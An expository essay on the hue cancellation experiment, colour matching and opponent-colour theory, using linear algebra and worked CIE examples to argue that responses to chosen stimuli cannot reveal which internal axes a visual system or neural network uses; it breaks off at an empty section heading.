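# Does probing with chosen stimuli reveal a network's internal representation? Hue cancellation as the test case

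## Lights, cone responses and internal codes

Hue cancellation measures how red, green, yellow or blue a light looks. An observer adds a second light, the cancelling light, to a test light until one of those hues disappears, and the amount added is the measurement. Dorothea Jameson and Leo Hurvich, psychologists at Eastman Kodak, published the method in 1955. Their measurements, plotted against wavelength, form two "valence curves", one for red-green and one for yellow-blue, which textbooks long presented as measurements of two colour channels in the brain. Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and Malo (2023), in *Psychophysics of Artificial Neural Networks Questions Classical Hue Cancellation Experiments*, obtained much the same curves from artificial networks that return their input unchanged and so have no colour channels of their own to measure. They attribute the curves to the eye's receptors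 and the experimenters' choice of lights.

A similar worry applies to inferring what an artificial neural network represents from its responses to chosen inputs. Judging either case requires some colour science and a more careful notion of "representation" than the usual one.

### From a light to three numbers

Physically, a light is a list of energies, one for each wavelength. If the list runs from 380 to 780 nanometres (nm) in steps of 5, it has 81 entries. In daylight the human retina reduces those 81 numbers to three.

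The eye has three types of cone, the receptor cells that respond best to long (L), middle (M) and short (S) wavelengths. Stockman and Rider (2023), in *Formulae for generating standard and individual human cone spectral sensitivities*, put the peaks of the three light-absorbing pigments at 551.9, 529.8 and 416.9 nm. The L and M peaks are only 22 nm apart, so nearly every light that excites one of these cones also excites the other. The eye also filters light before it reaches the cones. The standard lens passes only about 1.7% of the light at 400 nm, and a yellow pigment over the central retina absorbs more of the blue. Both vary from person to person, which is one reason two people with normal vision can disagree about a match.

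A single cone is colour-blind. Its output depends only on the rate at which it absorbs photons, a rule that vision scientists call univariance. Wavelength affects the chance that a photon is absorbed, but not the cone's response once it has been absorbed. *The Method of Silent Substitution for Examining Melanopsin Contributions to Pupil Control* illustrates the rule with three lights. Two are on either side of a receptor's peak wavelength, where its sensitivity is half the maximum. The third is at the peak and has half the energy of each of the others. The receptor gives the same output to all three, so no later stage of vision can tell from that output which light was present. Only a comparison between cone types recovers some of the wavelength information.

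In symbols, write E(λ) for the energy of the light at wavelength λ, and l(λ), m(λ) and s(λ) for the sensitivities of the three cone types. Then

L = Σ l(λ)E(λ),  M = Σ m(λ)E(λ),  S = Σ s(λ)E(λ),

where each sum runs over all wavelengths. The triple (L, M, S) is the light's cone response vector. When two lights fall on the same patch of retina their energies add at every wavelength, so the sums add too, and the vector for the mixture is the sum of the two separate vectors. Doubling a light doubles its vector.

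The sums count absorbed light, but the electrical response of the cells is far from proportional to it. The University of Pennsylvania's *color vision* course notes call it odd that colour matching is linear when the cells involved are so strongly non-linear. Matching can still be linear because two lights that produce equal absorptions in all three cone types give every later stage the same input, however non-linear those stages may be.

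### Why different lights match

Since 81 numbers are reduced to three, many different spectra produce the same triple. Colour scientists call such lights metamers. *How many surfaces can you distinguish by color?* gives the example of a pure 580 nm light, which looks yellow, and a mixture of 560 nm and 620 nm light, which looks identical to it when the two components are in the right balance.

The colour-matching experiment exploits this. An observer compares a test light with a mixture of three fixed lights, the primaries, and adjusts the primaries' intensities until the mixture looks the same as the test light. Three primaries suffice because there are three cone responses to equate, provided that no two of the primaries can match the third. For many test lights no mixture works, so the experimenter adds one primary to the test light instead and records its amount as negative.

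If the observer matches each wavelength in turn at equal energy, the amounts of the three primaries form three curves, called the colour-matching functions. Matches add as lights do, so these curves are enough to predict the match to any light. James Clerk Maxwell worked this out by 1860, with himself and his wife as the observers.

Different primaries give different curves. Wandell, Goossens and Brainard (2024), in *Deriving the cone fundamentals*, explain that all valid sets of curves are linear recodings of one another, and that the cone sensitivities are one such set. Matching therefore shows which lights the eye confuses, but not which of the infinitely many equivalent triples of curves belongs to the receptors. This was a serious problem for a long time. Hurvich and Jameson (1957), in *An Opponent-Process Theory of Color Vision*, looked back on about a hundred years of proposals for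 the right recoding and noted that nearly every serious adherent of the three-receptor theory had put forward at least one.

Other kinds of evidence ended the search, much of it from people who lack one cone type and so need only two primaries. Someone without L cones and someone without S cones share only the M cone. The weighted sums of each person's two matching functions form a plane in the space of possible curves. The two planes intersect in a line, which gives the M sensitivity up to a scale factor. Wandell and colleagues ran this calculation on data collected in the 1930s and 1950s and came within about 0.1 log units of the modern standard over most of the spectrum. Electrical measurements on cones also agree closely with the matching data. Still, the matching data would have looked the same if the pigments themselves had worked by opposition between colours, and Wandell and colleagues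 point out that Maxwell's functions would then have served colour photography just as well.

### XYZ coordinates and white

Industry needed one agreed set of curves long before anyone had secure cone sensitivities. The International Commission on Illumination (CIE) adopted one in 1931, and ISO's *Colorimetry* (2007) records how it came about. Seventeen observers, in experiments by Wright and by Guild, matched lights from about 400 to 700 nm. The CIE converted the averaged results to red, green and blue primaries at 700, 546.1 and 435.8 nm, which gave the functions r, g and b, and recoded those once more:

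x = n(0.49r + 0.31g + 0.20b)
y = n(0.17697r + 0.81240g + 0.01063b)
z = n(0.00r + 0.01g + 0.99b)

The constant n is 5.6508. Summing a light's energies with x, y and z as weights gives its coordinates X, Y and Z.

A committee chose the coefficients for convenience, so that all three curves are positive throughout the spectrum and y equals the standard curve for the eye's sensitivity to brightness. No physical light stimulates X alone, and nobody proposed that the retina contains an X receptor. XYZ carries the same information as the cone response vector, but on different axes.

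White also has to be defined by convention. An equal-energy light has the same energy at every wavelength, and the CIE scaled its units so that equal amounts of the red, green and blue primaries match it. Each row of coefficients above adds up to 1, so this light also has X = Y = Z. Often only the proportions matter. Dividing X and Y by X + Y + Z gives the chromaticity coordinates, which don't depend on intensity and are both 1/3 for equal-energy white. Vila-Tomás and colleagues used an equal-energy light as the grey reference for their networks. A human observer's own idea of grey may differ from it.

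### Helmholtz, Hering and the look of a colour

None of this specifies what a light looks like. The textbook chapter *Color* gives the example of a printed page. Indoors, under 100 units of illumination, the white paper reflects 90 units and the black ink 2. Outdoors, under 10,000 units, the ink reflects 200, more than the paper did indoors, but it still looks black. Two matched lights generally still match when their surroundings change, but the appearance of both can shift.

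The nineteenth-century dispute over colour was largely about how colours look. Thomas Young proposed three kinds of receptor in 1802, and Hermann von Helmholtz adopted the idea after first doubting it. In the simple form that Hurvich and Jameson describe, the Young-Helmholtz theory also gave each kind of receptor its own nerve fibre and its own sensation: red, green, and blue or violet. Yellow came from equal red and green excitation, and white from all three together.

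Ewald Hering started from how colours look. Orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow, and purple like a mixture of red and blue, but yellow does not look like a reddish green. Red, green, yellow and blue are called the unique hues because each appears to contain no trace of its neighbours. Red and green seem to exclude each other, as do yellow and blue. People see reddish blues and greenish blues but, under normal conditions, no reddish greens or yellowish blues. Hering concluded that vision rests on three paired processes, red-green, yellow-blue and white-black.

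A light that looks neither reddish nor greenish is in red-green equilibrium. Unique yellow and unique blue are both in this equilibrium, at about 572 and 475 nm respectively, according to *On the Nature of Unique Hues* (Mollon and Jordan, 1997). Unique green and unique red are in yellow-blue equilibrium, and white is in both equilibria.

Hering's pairs explain some facts that a theory of three separate sensations explains poorly. In inherited colour deficiency, and in some diseases of the visual system, hues disappear two at a time. When a coloured patch becomes very small, people lose the ability to tell yellow from blue before they lose red and green. Hurvich and Jameson used observations like these to argue for Hering while keeping the three receptor pigments. In their scheme, the pigments α, β and γ feed three opponent processes, and the red-green response is proportional to α + γ − 2β.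 This is an opponent code, a single signal that rises for one colour and falls for another. Since the scheme converts three receptor responses into three opponent responses, a Helmholtz stage in the receptors can precede a Hering stage in the nerves.

In the same paper, Hurvich and Jameson drew their scheme in two versions, one with each pigment in its own receptor and one with pigments mixed inside receptors. They conceded that the two could not be distinguished from visual behaviour.

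Physiologists soon found cells that one part of the spectrum excites and another inhibits, first in fish retinas and then in the lateral geniculate nucleus of monkeys, the relay between eye and cortex. Mollon and Jordan recount that many people took this as proof that Hering was right, but the details fit his theory less well. One main type of cell compares L with M, and the other compares S with some combination of L and M. Webster (2020), in *The Verriest Lecture*, notes that lights which change only the S comparison run from purple to yellow-green, and that unique yellow and unique blue fall roughly midway between the axes of these two comparisons. Opposition between cone signals is therefore about as well established as anything in the field, but Hering's two axes still have no agreed place in the brain.

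### The artificial counterpart

An artificial neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, computes weighted sums of them, and usually passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. The layer's output, called its activation vector, is h = f(Wx + b), where W contains the weights, b contains constants added to the sums, and f is the non-linear function. The next layer takes h as its input. In a network that handles images, the first x may be the pixel values. An activation vector is roughly analogous to the eye's cone responses (L, M, S), but it can have thousands of entries, and a researcher can read each one exactly.

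Few of those entries mean much individually. Researchers therefore often think of a feature, such as "this text is in French", as a direction v in activation space, so that the more strongly an input has the feature, the further h lies along v. The weighted sum v·h measures how far. This is a working hypothesis about trained networks and doesn't follow from the definition of a network.

L − M is a weighted sum of the L, M and S cone responses, with weights 1, −1 and 0. Anyone who has the three responses can calculate it, so being able to calculate it is not evidence that the retina does. The same caution applies to a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations that a researcher fits to predict some property of the input.

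### Three questions about a representation

"What is the internal representation?" sounds like one question and hides three, about information, axes and use.

The information a stage preserves depends on which inputs it keeps distinct. Two metamers produce the same cone responses, so the difference between them is lost at that stage, and matching experiments are an excellent way to detect this loss. Likewise, two inputs that produce the same activation vector are indistinguishable to every layer that depends only on that vector.

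The axes of an internal code are the quantities that its individual cells or units carry. For example, a light might produce cone responses (L, M, S) of (6, 4, 1). A system could hold those three numbers, or it could hold L + M, L − M and S, which are 10, 2 and 1. Each triple can be calculated from the other, so both systems hold the same information, but only the second has a unit that carries L − M. Behaviour alone can fail to reveal which axes a network uses. If we multiply a network's activation vector by any invertible matrix A and the next layer's weights by the inverse of A, the network still gives exactly the same output for every input, but its axes are different.

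A signal can lie along a clear axis and still contribute nothing to the behaviour under study. Webster describes a proposal, still open, that the familiar cone-opponent cells may serve tasks such as dividing a scene into objects, while the colours people see depend on a smaller circuit that physiologists may have overlooked. If so, someone could record from the familiar cells, describe their axes correctly and still be wrong about the source of perceived hue. To find out whether a signal is used, an experimenter has to alter it and see what changes downstream.

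Jameson and Hurvich used their curves mainly to identify the axes of the internal code, and they also assumed that activity along those axes produces the hues people report. The result from Vila-Tomás and colleagues bears on the axes. A network that passes the L, M and S cone responses on unchanged loses no information about them and has no red-green unit, yet hue cancellation still yields a red-green curve.

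## How Jameson and Hurvich measured opponent colours in 1955

Hering set out his theory in words, without measurements. Jameson and Hurvich wanted to measure, for example, how much yellow a light of 560 nm produces compared with one of 600 nm. They took their method from the theory, calling it "implicit in the opponents theory itself". If a single process produces both yellow and blue by responding in opposite directions, then a light that produces a certain amount of blue should exactly cancel an equal amount of yellow. The observer only has to notice when a hue has gone, not estimate how strong it is. The experiment assumes that yellow and blue are opposed and measures how much of either hue each wavelength produces.

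### One measurement, step by step

Two people took part, identified as H and J, which are also the initials of Hurvich and Jameson. Suppose H, who has adapted to neutral light of moderate brightness, looks at a 560 nm test light that fills a field one degree across, about twice the width of the full Moon. The field looks yellowish green. The experimenter superimposes a blue cancelling light, which for H always has a wavelength of 475 nm. A little blue weakens the yellow, and too much turns the field bluish. Somewhere in between, H reports that the field looks neither yellow nor blue. The experimenter records the energy of the blue light at that point and moves on to the next test wavelength.

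At the end point the field still looks green, because the blue light has removed only the yellow. H does not match the field to white or any other reference. Larimer, Krantz and Cicerone (1974), in *Opponent-process additivity*, describe the end points for other test lights. Cancelling the red leaves a bluish white if the test light is violet and a yellowish white if it is orange. Cancelling the yellow in the orange light instead leaves a reddish colour.

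The test lights were equally bright, so their energies differed, but Jameson and Hurvich plotted their results for lights of equal energy. To convert the results, they divided the amount of cancelling light by the energy of the test light. If a test light of 2 units needs 3 units of blue to cancel its yellow, its yellow value is 1.5 per unit of energy. This assumes that a test light with twice the energy would need twice as much blue.

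### Four cancellations and two curves

The blue light works only on test lights that look yellowish. Jameson and Hurvich needed three more cancelling lights to cover the remaining hues. Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and Malo (2023), in *Artificial psychophysics questions classical hue cancellation experiments*, the journal version of the study of artificial networks, give the wavelengths:

| Hue to remove | Test lights that contain it | Cancelling light for J / H | Place on the curves |
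|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | yellow-greens, yellow, oranges | blue, 467 / 475 nm | yellow-blue, positive |
| Blue | violets, blue, blue-greens | yellow, 588 / 580 nm | yellow-blue, negative |
| Red | violets, oranges | green, 490 / 500 nm | red-green, positive |
| Green | blue-greens, green, yellow-greens | red, 700 / 700 nm | red-green, negative |

Most test lights contain two hues, so they appear in two rows. At 560 nm, H sees a yellowish green and cancels the yellow with blue light in one session and the green with red light in another. The observer adjusts one cancelling light at a time, and the experimenter chooses the one suited to that part of the spectrum.

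Three of the four cancelling lights differ between J and H because people differ in where they see the unique hues. According to York University's *Hue Cancellation Method*, a short teaching page, the experimenters first found each observer's unique red, green, yellow and blue and then used those as the cancelling lights. That can't be quite right for red, because Hurvich and Jameson describe the long-wave end of the spectrum as yellow-red, and Larimer and colleagues had to use a light outside the spectrum to get a unique red. So the 700 nm light adds a little yellow while it removes green. This should do no harm, since the observer judges only whether any red or green is left.

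The experiment yields four sets of positive amounts, because the amount of light added cannot be negative. To combine them into two curves, Jameson and Hurvich plotted redness and yellowness as positive and greenness and blueness as negative. They called these signs arbitrary. Swapping the signs of redness and greenness would only turn their curve upside down. The minus sign is therefore not evidence of inhibition in a nerve cell, although it is easy to read it that way.

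The two halves of a curve also need a common unit, since one is measured in green light and the other in red. Experimenters usually mix the two cancelling lights until the mixture looks neither reddish nor greenish, and count those amounts as equal. Comparing the heights of the two curves requires another rule, because cancelling yellow with blue doesn't show how a yellow compares with a green.

### The shape of the curves

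At the short-wave end, the red-green curve is positive because violet looks reddish. It falls to zero at unique blue, is negative through the greens, returns to zero at unique yellow, and is positive again through orange and red. The yellow-blue curve is negative from violet to blue-green, crosses zero only at unique green, and is positive at longer wavelengths.

If the York account is right about the other three lights, the red-green curve should cross zero at 467 and 588 nm for J and at 475 and 580 nm for H, and the yellow-blue curve should cross at 490 nm for J and 500 nm for H. At a crossing, the observer adds no cancelling light. These points are only the wavelengths of each person's unique hues, which the experimenters could have found without cancelling anything.

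Between the crossings, the new information is in the heights of the curves. *Cone Photoreceptor Sensitivities and Unique Hue Chromatic Responses* compiles the few published sets of cancellation data and puts the two red peaks at about 440–445 and 610–615 nm. The blue, green and yellow peaks fall at about 440–450, 530–540 and 560–570 nm, close to the average peak sensitivities that the same paper lists for the S, M and L cones (443, 535 and 565 nm). These cone values are for light arriving at the front of the eye, so they include filtering by the lens and differ from the pigment peaks given earlier. The receptors evidently have a strong influence on the curves. The compilation leaves out H's data, which are half of the original evidence, as suspect because H's green and yellow peaks were too similar.

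### What the authors concluded in 1957

Two years later Hurvich and Jameson built a general theory on these measurements. They added a third curve, for whiteness, which they had measured separately from the faintest visible light at each wavelength, and treated the three curves as the variables of Hering's theory. They assumed that the curves were "directly correlated with the response activity of the visual nervous tissue", meaning the retina, the optic nerve and the visual centres of the brain. They also warned against reading them as the absorption curves of the eye's pigments, about which, they wrote, the data "tell us nothing". Vila-Tomás and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite.

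This is an assumption because no step of the cancellation procedure measures neural activity. Hurvich and Jameson supported it by showing how much the curves could explain, but their examples differ a good deal in what they can prove.

They began with colour matching. Write r(λ), y(λ) and w(λ) for the red-green, yellow-blue and white values of a light of wavelength λ and unit energy. A mixture of lights at 460, 530 and 650 nm, in amounts a, b and c, should match that light when all three values agree:

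a·r(460) + b·r(530) + c·r(650) = r(λ)
a·y(460) + b·y(530) + c·y(650) = y(λ)
a·w(460) + b·w(530) + c·w(650) = w(λ)

Hurvich and Jameson solved these equations across the spectrum for observers H and J and plotted the amounts beside matching data from two other observers. Agreement tests the measurements, but it can't favour opponent axes, because the solution for a, b and c stays the same when r, y and w are replaced by any invertible recoding of them, such as three all-positive curves.

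They also did the calculation in reverse, deriving opponent curves from colour-matching data and assumed wavelengths for the unique hues, without any cancelling. They used these derived curves in their theoretical model, preferring the CIE's average observer to a small number of individuals. They found the derived curves smoother than the measured ones but otherwise quite similar.

Hurvich and Jameson had a better argument based on brightness. When a spectral light gets brighter, violets and blue-greens look bluer, while oranges and yellow-greens look yellower. They explained this by supposing that the yellow-blue response grows faster than the red-green one, by roughly 20% for each tenfold increase in light. They then predicted which wavelengths would keep a constant hue as the light changed and compared the prediction with measurements that D. M. Purdy had published in 1937. A rule that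 stretches one curve but not the other depends on the choice of axes, so this comparison provides a kind of evidence that colour matching cannot. But they chose 20% as a reasonable value without measuring it exactly, and the evidence concerns how colours look at different intensities, so it does not locate the two processes in any particular tissue.

Colour blindness seemed to offer similar support. If we delete only the red-green curve, the model predicts that wavelengths shorter than the normal observer's unique green look blue, longer ones look yellow, and the boundary looks neutral. Hurvich and Jameson identified this pattern with deuteranopia, a common form of red-green blindness, and explained it as the loss of a neural process in an eye with normal pigments. The model described deuteranopes' colours well, but this explanation put the defect in the wrong place. According to the current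 explanation, deuteranopes lack working M cones, and Mollon and Jordan note that women who carry the condition are thought to have fewer M cones than usual. Without M cones, no later stage can compare L-cone and M-cone signals, so red-green discrimination fails even if the neural process is intact.

### Two concessions in the same paper

Hurvich and Jameson knew that behaviour can leave an internal mechanism undetermined, and they used this point against the rival Young-Helmholtz theory. They wrote that colour-matching curves record the amounts of three physical lights, not the theory's three sensations, and that each choice of lights gives "a different and equally valid triad" of curves.

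The experimenter also chooses the cancelling lights, but Hurvich and Jameson did not ask whether their curves depended on that choice. If lights in red-green equilibrium stay in equilibrium when brightened or mixed together, a different cancelling light changes only the scale of the curve, not its shape. Larimer and colleagues, who tested this condition in 1974, point out that Hurvich and Jameson had assumed it implicitly.

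Hurvich and Jameson also conceded that visual behaviour could not show which of the two receptor wirings was correct. They argued that their theory holds either way, since both wirings have three independent pigments feeding three opponent processes. They could also adjust the pigment curves, because nobody had yet measured the human pigments, and they chose whatever shapes would produce the opponent responses under the connections they had postulated. They expected biochemists to replace these guesses but did not think this would disturb the basic theory.

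Different pigments and different wiring could produce the same opponent curves under the theory, so the curves give little support to any particular internal arrangement. Hurvich and Jameson were not ready to name a specific neural correlate. They thought it more likely that a colour corresponds to a state of the nervous tissue than to activity in a dedicated red-green or yellow-blue cell. Their paper ends by calling the opponent theory a "fruitful working hypothesis".

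### How the result entered the textbooks

Later readers were often less cautious. In a passage from his vision textbook that Vila-Tomás and colleagues quote, Brian Wandell credits several findings from the mid-1950s with having "catapulted" opponent theory from a model for colour specialists to a central idea in vision science. He lists hue cancellation first, because it gave other scientists a way to quantify Hering's idea. In 1990, Peter Lennie and colleagues referred to red-green and yellow-blue mechanisms "whose existence is so firmly established by psychophysics", even though few of the cells they recorded in the visual cortex of monkeys behaved like such mechanisms.

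Cells that produce the sensations of red and green should not respond to unique yellow or unique blue. Wandell notes that cells in the monkey's lateral geniculate nucleus that compare L with M respond weakly near unique yellow but have no second null point near unique blue, and he concludes that these cells are only loosely connected to perceived hue. Webster describes the same mismatch in early recordings by Russell De Valois and colleagues. The cells' responses did not change sign at wavelengths shorter than unique blue. If these responses determined hue, those lights would look greenish blue, but people see them as violet. The cells proposed to explain the cancellation curve therefore lacked its short-wave red lobe, one of its most distinctive features.

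Modellers responded by adding another stage, in which the brain recombines these cells' signals into Hering's two pairs. Mollon and Jordan asked what evidence there was for such a stage and found that researchers most often cited Jameson and Hurvich's cancellation data. They thought the data were not enough to support it. An experimenter could instead ask people to pick out all the lights, including mixtures, that look neither reddish nor greenish, and then reconstruct the cancellation curve by ordinary colorimetry. In their view, cancellation is an extended way of locating the unique hues, and it gives no more evidence for another stage in the brain than Hering's original observation that some hues look pure and others mixed.

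## The algebra of cancellation and change of basis

Mollon and Jordan's claim that ordinary colorimetry can reproduce a cancellation curve is easy to check, because lights add like vectors. The calculation requires the colour-matching functions, a white light and one other light.

### Three lights as axes

Write v for the cone response vector of a test light, P1 and P2 for the vectors of two cancelling lights, and W for the vector of white. Provided that no two of P1, P2 and W match the third in any amounts, positive or negative, the three can serve as axes. Every light then has exactly one set of amounts a, b and c for which

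v = aP1 + bP2 + cW.

Suppose P1 is the green cancelling light and P2 the blue one. Blue and white are both in red-green equilibrium. If mixtures of equilibrium lights stay in equilibrium, then bP2 + cW looks neither reddish nor greenish, whatever b and c are. The term aP1 would then account for all the redness or greenness in v, so a is negative for a reddish test light, and the experimenter cancels the redness by adding |a|P1. For a greenish test light, a is positive, and the experimenter needs the red cancelling light.

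The cross product gives a formula for a. For vectors u and w it is defined as

u×w = (u₂w₃ − u₃w₂, u₃w₁ − u₁w₃, u₁w₂ − u₂w₁),

and it is perpendicular to both u and w. So P2×W has a dot product of zero with P2 and with W. Taking the dot product of P2×W with each side of the first equation removes two of the three terms on the right and leaves

v·(P2×W) = a P1·(P2×W),

so that

a = v·(P2×W) / P1·(P2×W).

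The cancelling light P1 appears only in the denominator, which is the same number for every test wavelength. Replacing one green cancelling light with another therefore stretches or shrinks the curve, and may turn it upside down, but does not otherwise change its shape. Larimer and colleagues proved the same result for human observers without using coordinates.

The shape of the red-green curve depends on W and on P2, the blue light, even though the blue light is off while an observer cancels red. A human observer's judgement that no red or green is left determines the plane of equilibrium lights, and unique blue is useful in the formula only because it lies in that plane. A device that only matches lights to a grey makes no such judgement, so the experimenter's choice of P2 sets the plane.

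Vila-Tomás and colleagues use the same construction to explain their simulations. They put the three new axes into a matrix and invert it, and the rows of the inverse are cross products like the one above, divided by the same kind of denominator. Since the length of each axis affects only the height of a curve, they adjust the lengths to best fit the 1955 curves. The agreement in overall height therefore doesn't support their account, though the agreement in shape may.

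A valence curve doesn't measure how red a light looks. In the formula, adding white to v changes c but not a, so a vivid red light and the same light diluted with white need equal amounts of green to cancel them. Yet the diluted light looks less red, as Larimer and colleagues point out.

### The same curve in any coordinates

Nothing so far depends on using cone responses. The quantity v·(P2×W) is the determinant of the three-by-three matrix whose columns are v, P2 and W. If an invertible matrix A recodes every light, those columns become Av, AP2 and AW, and the determinant is multiplied by det A. The same happens to the denominator, so det A cancels out of the ratio:

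det[Av, AP2, AW] / det[AP1, AP2, AW] = det[v, P2, W] / det[P1, P2, W].

Cone responses, CIE XYZ and a linear opponent code must therefore give the same value of a for the same lights. Even a cancellation curve measured without error can't show which of them a system uses.

The weights depend on the coordinates. A curve that is nearly X − Y in XYZ has different weights when written in terms of L, M and S. A simple formula in one set of coordinates is therefore not evidence that any cell computes it.

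### A numerical example

The website Munsell Colour Science for Painters reproduces the 1931 colour-matching functions at 5 nm steps from Wyszecki and Stiles's handbook *Color Science*. The CIE (2007) left these values unchanged when it revised its standard, and the Ocean Optics Web Book gives the same three numbers for 500 nm. Each row of the table holds the X, Y and Z of one unit of light at that wavelength:

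| Wavelength | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 475 nm | 0.1421 | 0.1126 | 1.0419 |
| 500 nm | 0.0049 | 0.3230 | 0.2720 |
| 530 nm | 0.1655 | 0.8620 | 0.0422 |

Each of the three columns of the full table sums to about 21.37, as it should for an equal-energy white, so we can take W as (1, 1, 1).

For the red-green curve, let P2 be the 475 nm light that H used as a blue. Then

P2×W = (0.1126 − 1.0419, 1.0419 − 0.1421, 0.1421 − 0.1126) = (−0.929, 0.900, 0.030).

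Reversing the signs, so that red is positive as in the 1955 plots, gives

red-green value = 0.929X − 0.900Y − 0.030Z.

At 610 nm, where X is 1.0026, Y is 0.5030 and Z is almost zero, the value is about 0.48, and at 530 nm it is about −0.62. Dividing these values by the value of the cancelling light gives the amount of that light needed. H's green light at 500 nm has a value of −0.294, so about 1.6 units of it cancel the red in one unit of 610 nm light. The red light at 700 nm has a value of only 0.0069, because the eye is so insensitive there, so about 90 units of it are needed to cancel the green in one unit of 530 nm light. Without a common unit for the two cancelling lights, the green half of the curve would be far larger than the red half.

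The yellow-blue curve needs a light in yellow-blue equilibrium instead. With H's 500 nm green as P2, the weights are 0.051, 0.267 and −0.318. Applying the two sets of weights to the whole table gives curves with these features, to the nearest table entry for the peaks:

| P2 | Weights on X, Y, Z | Crosses zero at | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 475 nm | 0.929, −0.900, −0.030 | 475 and 577 nm | 440 nm (red), 530 nm (green), 610 nm (red) |
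| 500 nm | 0.051, 0.267, −0.318 | 500 nm | 445 nm (blue), 565 nm (yellow) |

All five calculated peaks fall within the ranges given earlier for the published cancellation data. The calculation used color-matching data from the 1920s, an equal-energy white, and two wavelengths. It did not use cancellation measurements or assume anything about nerve cells.

These weights are also close to those in two linear functions of the CIE coordinates that Deane Judd, an American colour scientist, proposed in 1951 to describe Hering's theory. Larimer and colleagues plotted the 1955 data beside Judd's functions. Apart from scale, his red-green value is X − Y and his yellow-blue value is Y − Z. The first crosses zero at about 477 and 578 nm and the second at about 498 nm, all within 2 nm of the crossings in the table.

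Judd's formulas are simple partly because of how the CIE set up its axes. When white is (1, 1, 1), the plane containing white and the Z axis is X = Y, and the plane containing white and the X axis is Y = Z. The Z axis happens to lie close to the plane through white and a 475 nm blue, so X − Y is a good red-green formula. Larimer and colleagues considered the fit to the 1955 data an inconclusive test of linearity because H and J differed from each other and from the people whose matches went into the CIE standard.

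### Changing the blue light to a green one

Replacing 475 nm with 530 nm while keeping the same white gives weights of −0.820, 0.123 and 0.697, after a change of sign. The new curve is positive below 530 nm, with a peak near 450 nm, and negative above it, with a minimum near 600 nm. It has one fewer zero crossing than the previous curve, and the short-wave lobe has merged with the middle one.

This curve does not usefully describe red and green. A 577 nm light, which H would see as close to pure yellow, has a value of about −0.6, near the bottom of the curve. But because the curve has both positive and negative values, like the classical one, someone who didn't know how it arose could easily mistake it for the response of an opponent channel.

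No human observer cancelling red would treat a 530 nm light as being in red-green equilibrium, because it looks green. The formula, however, works equally well with 530 nm or 475 nm, since both give a valid set of axes.

### Why both signs must appear

The two signs are often taken as the mark of opponent processing, but any linear function that is zero at white must have them.

Let f(v) = n·v be such a function, with f(W) = 0. White light is a mixture of spectral lights. If it has energy e(λ) at wavelength λ, and c(λ) is the vector for one unit of light at that wavelength, then W = Σ e(λ)c(λ), and because f is linear

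0 = f(W) = Σ e(λ) f(c(λ)).

The energies e(λ) are positive, so a sum of f(c(λ)) weighted by them can be zero only if every f(c(λ)) is zero or if some are positive and others negative. They can't all be zero, because then all spectral lights would lie in a single plane and two primaries would be enough to match any of them, whereas people with normal colour vision need three. So f must be positive at some wavelengths and negative at others.

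The argument works for daylight or any other white that contains the whole spectrum. For an equal-energy white, the positive and negative areas under the curve must also be equal. By contrast, X, Y and Z can be positive throughout the spectrum because none of them is zero at white.

The choice of P2 therefore can't affect whether the curve changes sign, only where it does so. It has little freedom even there. Every linear function that is zero at (1, 1, 1) has weights that add up to zero, so it can be written as

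p(X − Y) + q(Y − Z)

for some numbers p and q. Multiplying p and q by the same number only rescales the curve, so its shape depends on their ratio alone. One zero crossing is enough to fix that ratio. Once the experimenter has chosen a white and decided that 475 nm is to be a zero, the second crossing at 577 nm follows, and so does the relative height of every point between them.

Choosing a different wavelength for P2 amounts to rotating a plane about the white axis. For wavelengths from about 494 to 570 nm, which include all the clear greens, the plane meets the spectrum only once, and the curve has two lobes. For any other wavelength, the plane meets the spectrum twice, at complementary wavelengths, which can be mixed to make white. The curve then has three lobes, and the violet end has the same sign as the red end.

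If red-green equilibrium is linear and includes both white and a blue near 475 nm, violet lights must need green to cancel them. Jameson and Hurvich could therefore have predicted the short-wave red lobe, which was missing from the responses of cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus, from the position of unique blue, so it is not a separate discovery of the cancellation experiment.

We can check the 1955 observers in the same way. With an equal-energy white, the partner of H's blue at 475 nm is 577 nm, close to the 580 nm light that H used as yellow. J's blue was 467 nm, whose partner is about 574 nm, but J used 588 nm as yellow. If J's lights were unique hues, then J's white was not an equal-energy one, or J's colour matches differed from the standard observer's, or J's equilibrium lights did not lie in a plane, but we can't tell which from the wavelengths alone.

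Krantz, one of Larimer's co-authors, gave the general result for human observers in 1974. If lights in each kind of equilibrium stay in it when brightened or mixed with one another, the two cancellation curves follow from ordinary colour matching with three primaries: one light from each equilibrium and one that looks achromatic. An observer's matches therefore contain most of the information in the curves. Only judgements of hue can supply the rest, which is the observer's own white and the position of each equilibrium plane.

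### Matching and non-linear codes

The determinant argument covers linear recodings, but brains and artificial networks are seldom linear. For perfect matches, linearity turns out not to matter.

Let g be any one-to-one network that maps cone response vectors to internal codes, so that different inputs always give different codes. The experimenter adds cancelling lights to a test light to get a mixture with vector m, and accepts it as a match to white, whose vector is W, when g(m) = g(W). Since g is one-to-one, this happens exactly when m = W, a condition that doesn't depend on g. All one-to-one networks therefore give the same set of perfect matches, however different they are inside, and the experimenter can't tell them apart by matching.

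The light in the earlier example has cone responses (6, 4, 1). One network passes these numbers on unchanged, a second recodes them as (10, 2, 1), and a third cubes them to get (216, 64, 1). In all three networks, another light matches this one only if its cone responses are also (6, 4, 1). A fourth network that kept only L + M and S would turn both (6, 4, 1) and (5, 5, 1) into (10, 1), so those two lights would match in that network but not in the other three.

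The proof applies only to perfect matches. When the available lights can't produce one, the experimenter has to accept the smallest difference between codes, and the size of that difference depends on g. A third light with responses (6, 4, 2) differs from the first by 1 in the network that passes numbers on and by 7 in the one that cubes them. The closest available match may therefore differ between two networks. Noise has a similar effect, since it turns a perfect match into a range of acceptable ones.

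Adaptation to coloured light is a natural example, in human vision, of a recoding that preserves colour matches. Because matches still hold after adaptation, Hurvich and Jameson inferred that adaptation can multiply a pigment's whole absorption curve by a constant but can't change the curve's shape. In vector terms, adaptation multiplies each of the three receptor responses by its own constant, which is an invertible change.

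The valence curves change with adaptation. After adaptation to red light, the wavelength that used to look pure yellow looks strongly greenish, and so does the one that used to look pure blue. Hurvich and Jameson calculated a new red-green curve for this state, which crosses zero at different wavelengths. An observer's valence curves can therefore change while their colour matches stay the same, so the matches can't determine where the curves cross zero.

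### Schrödinger's change of coordinates

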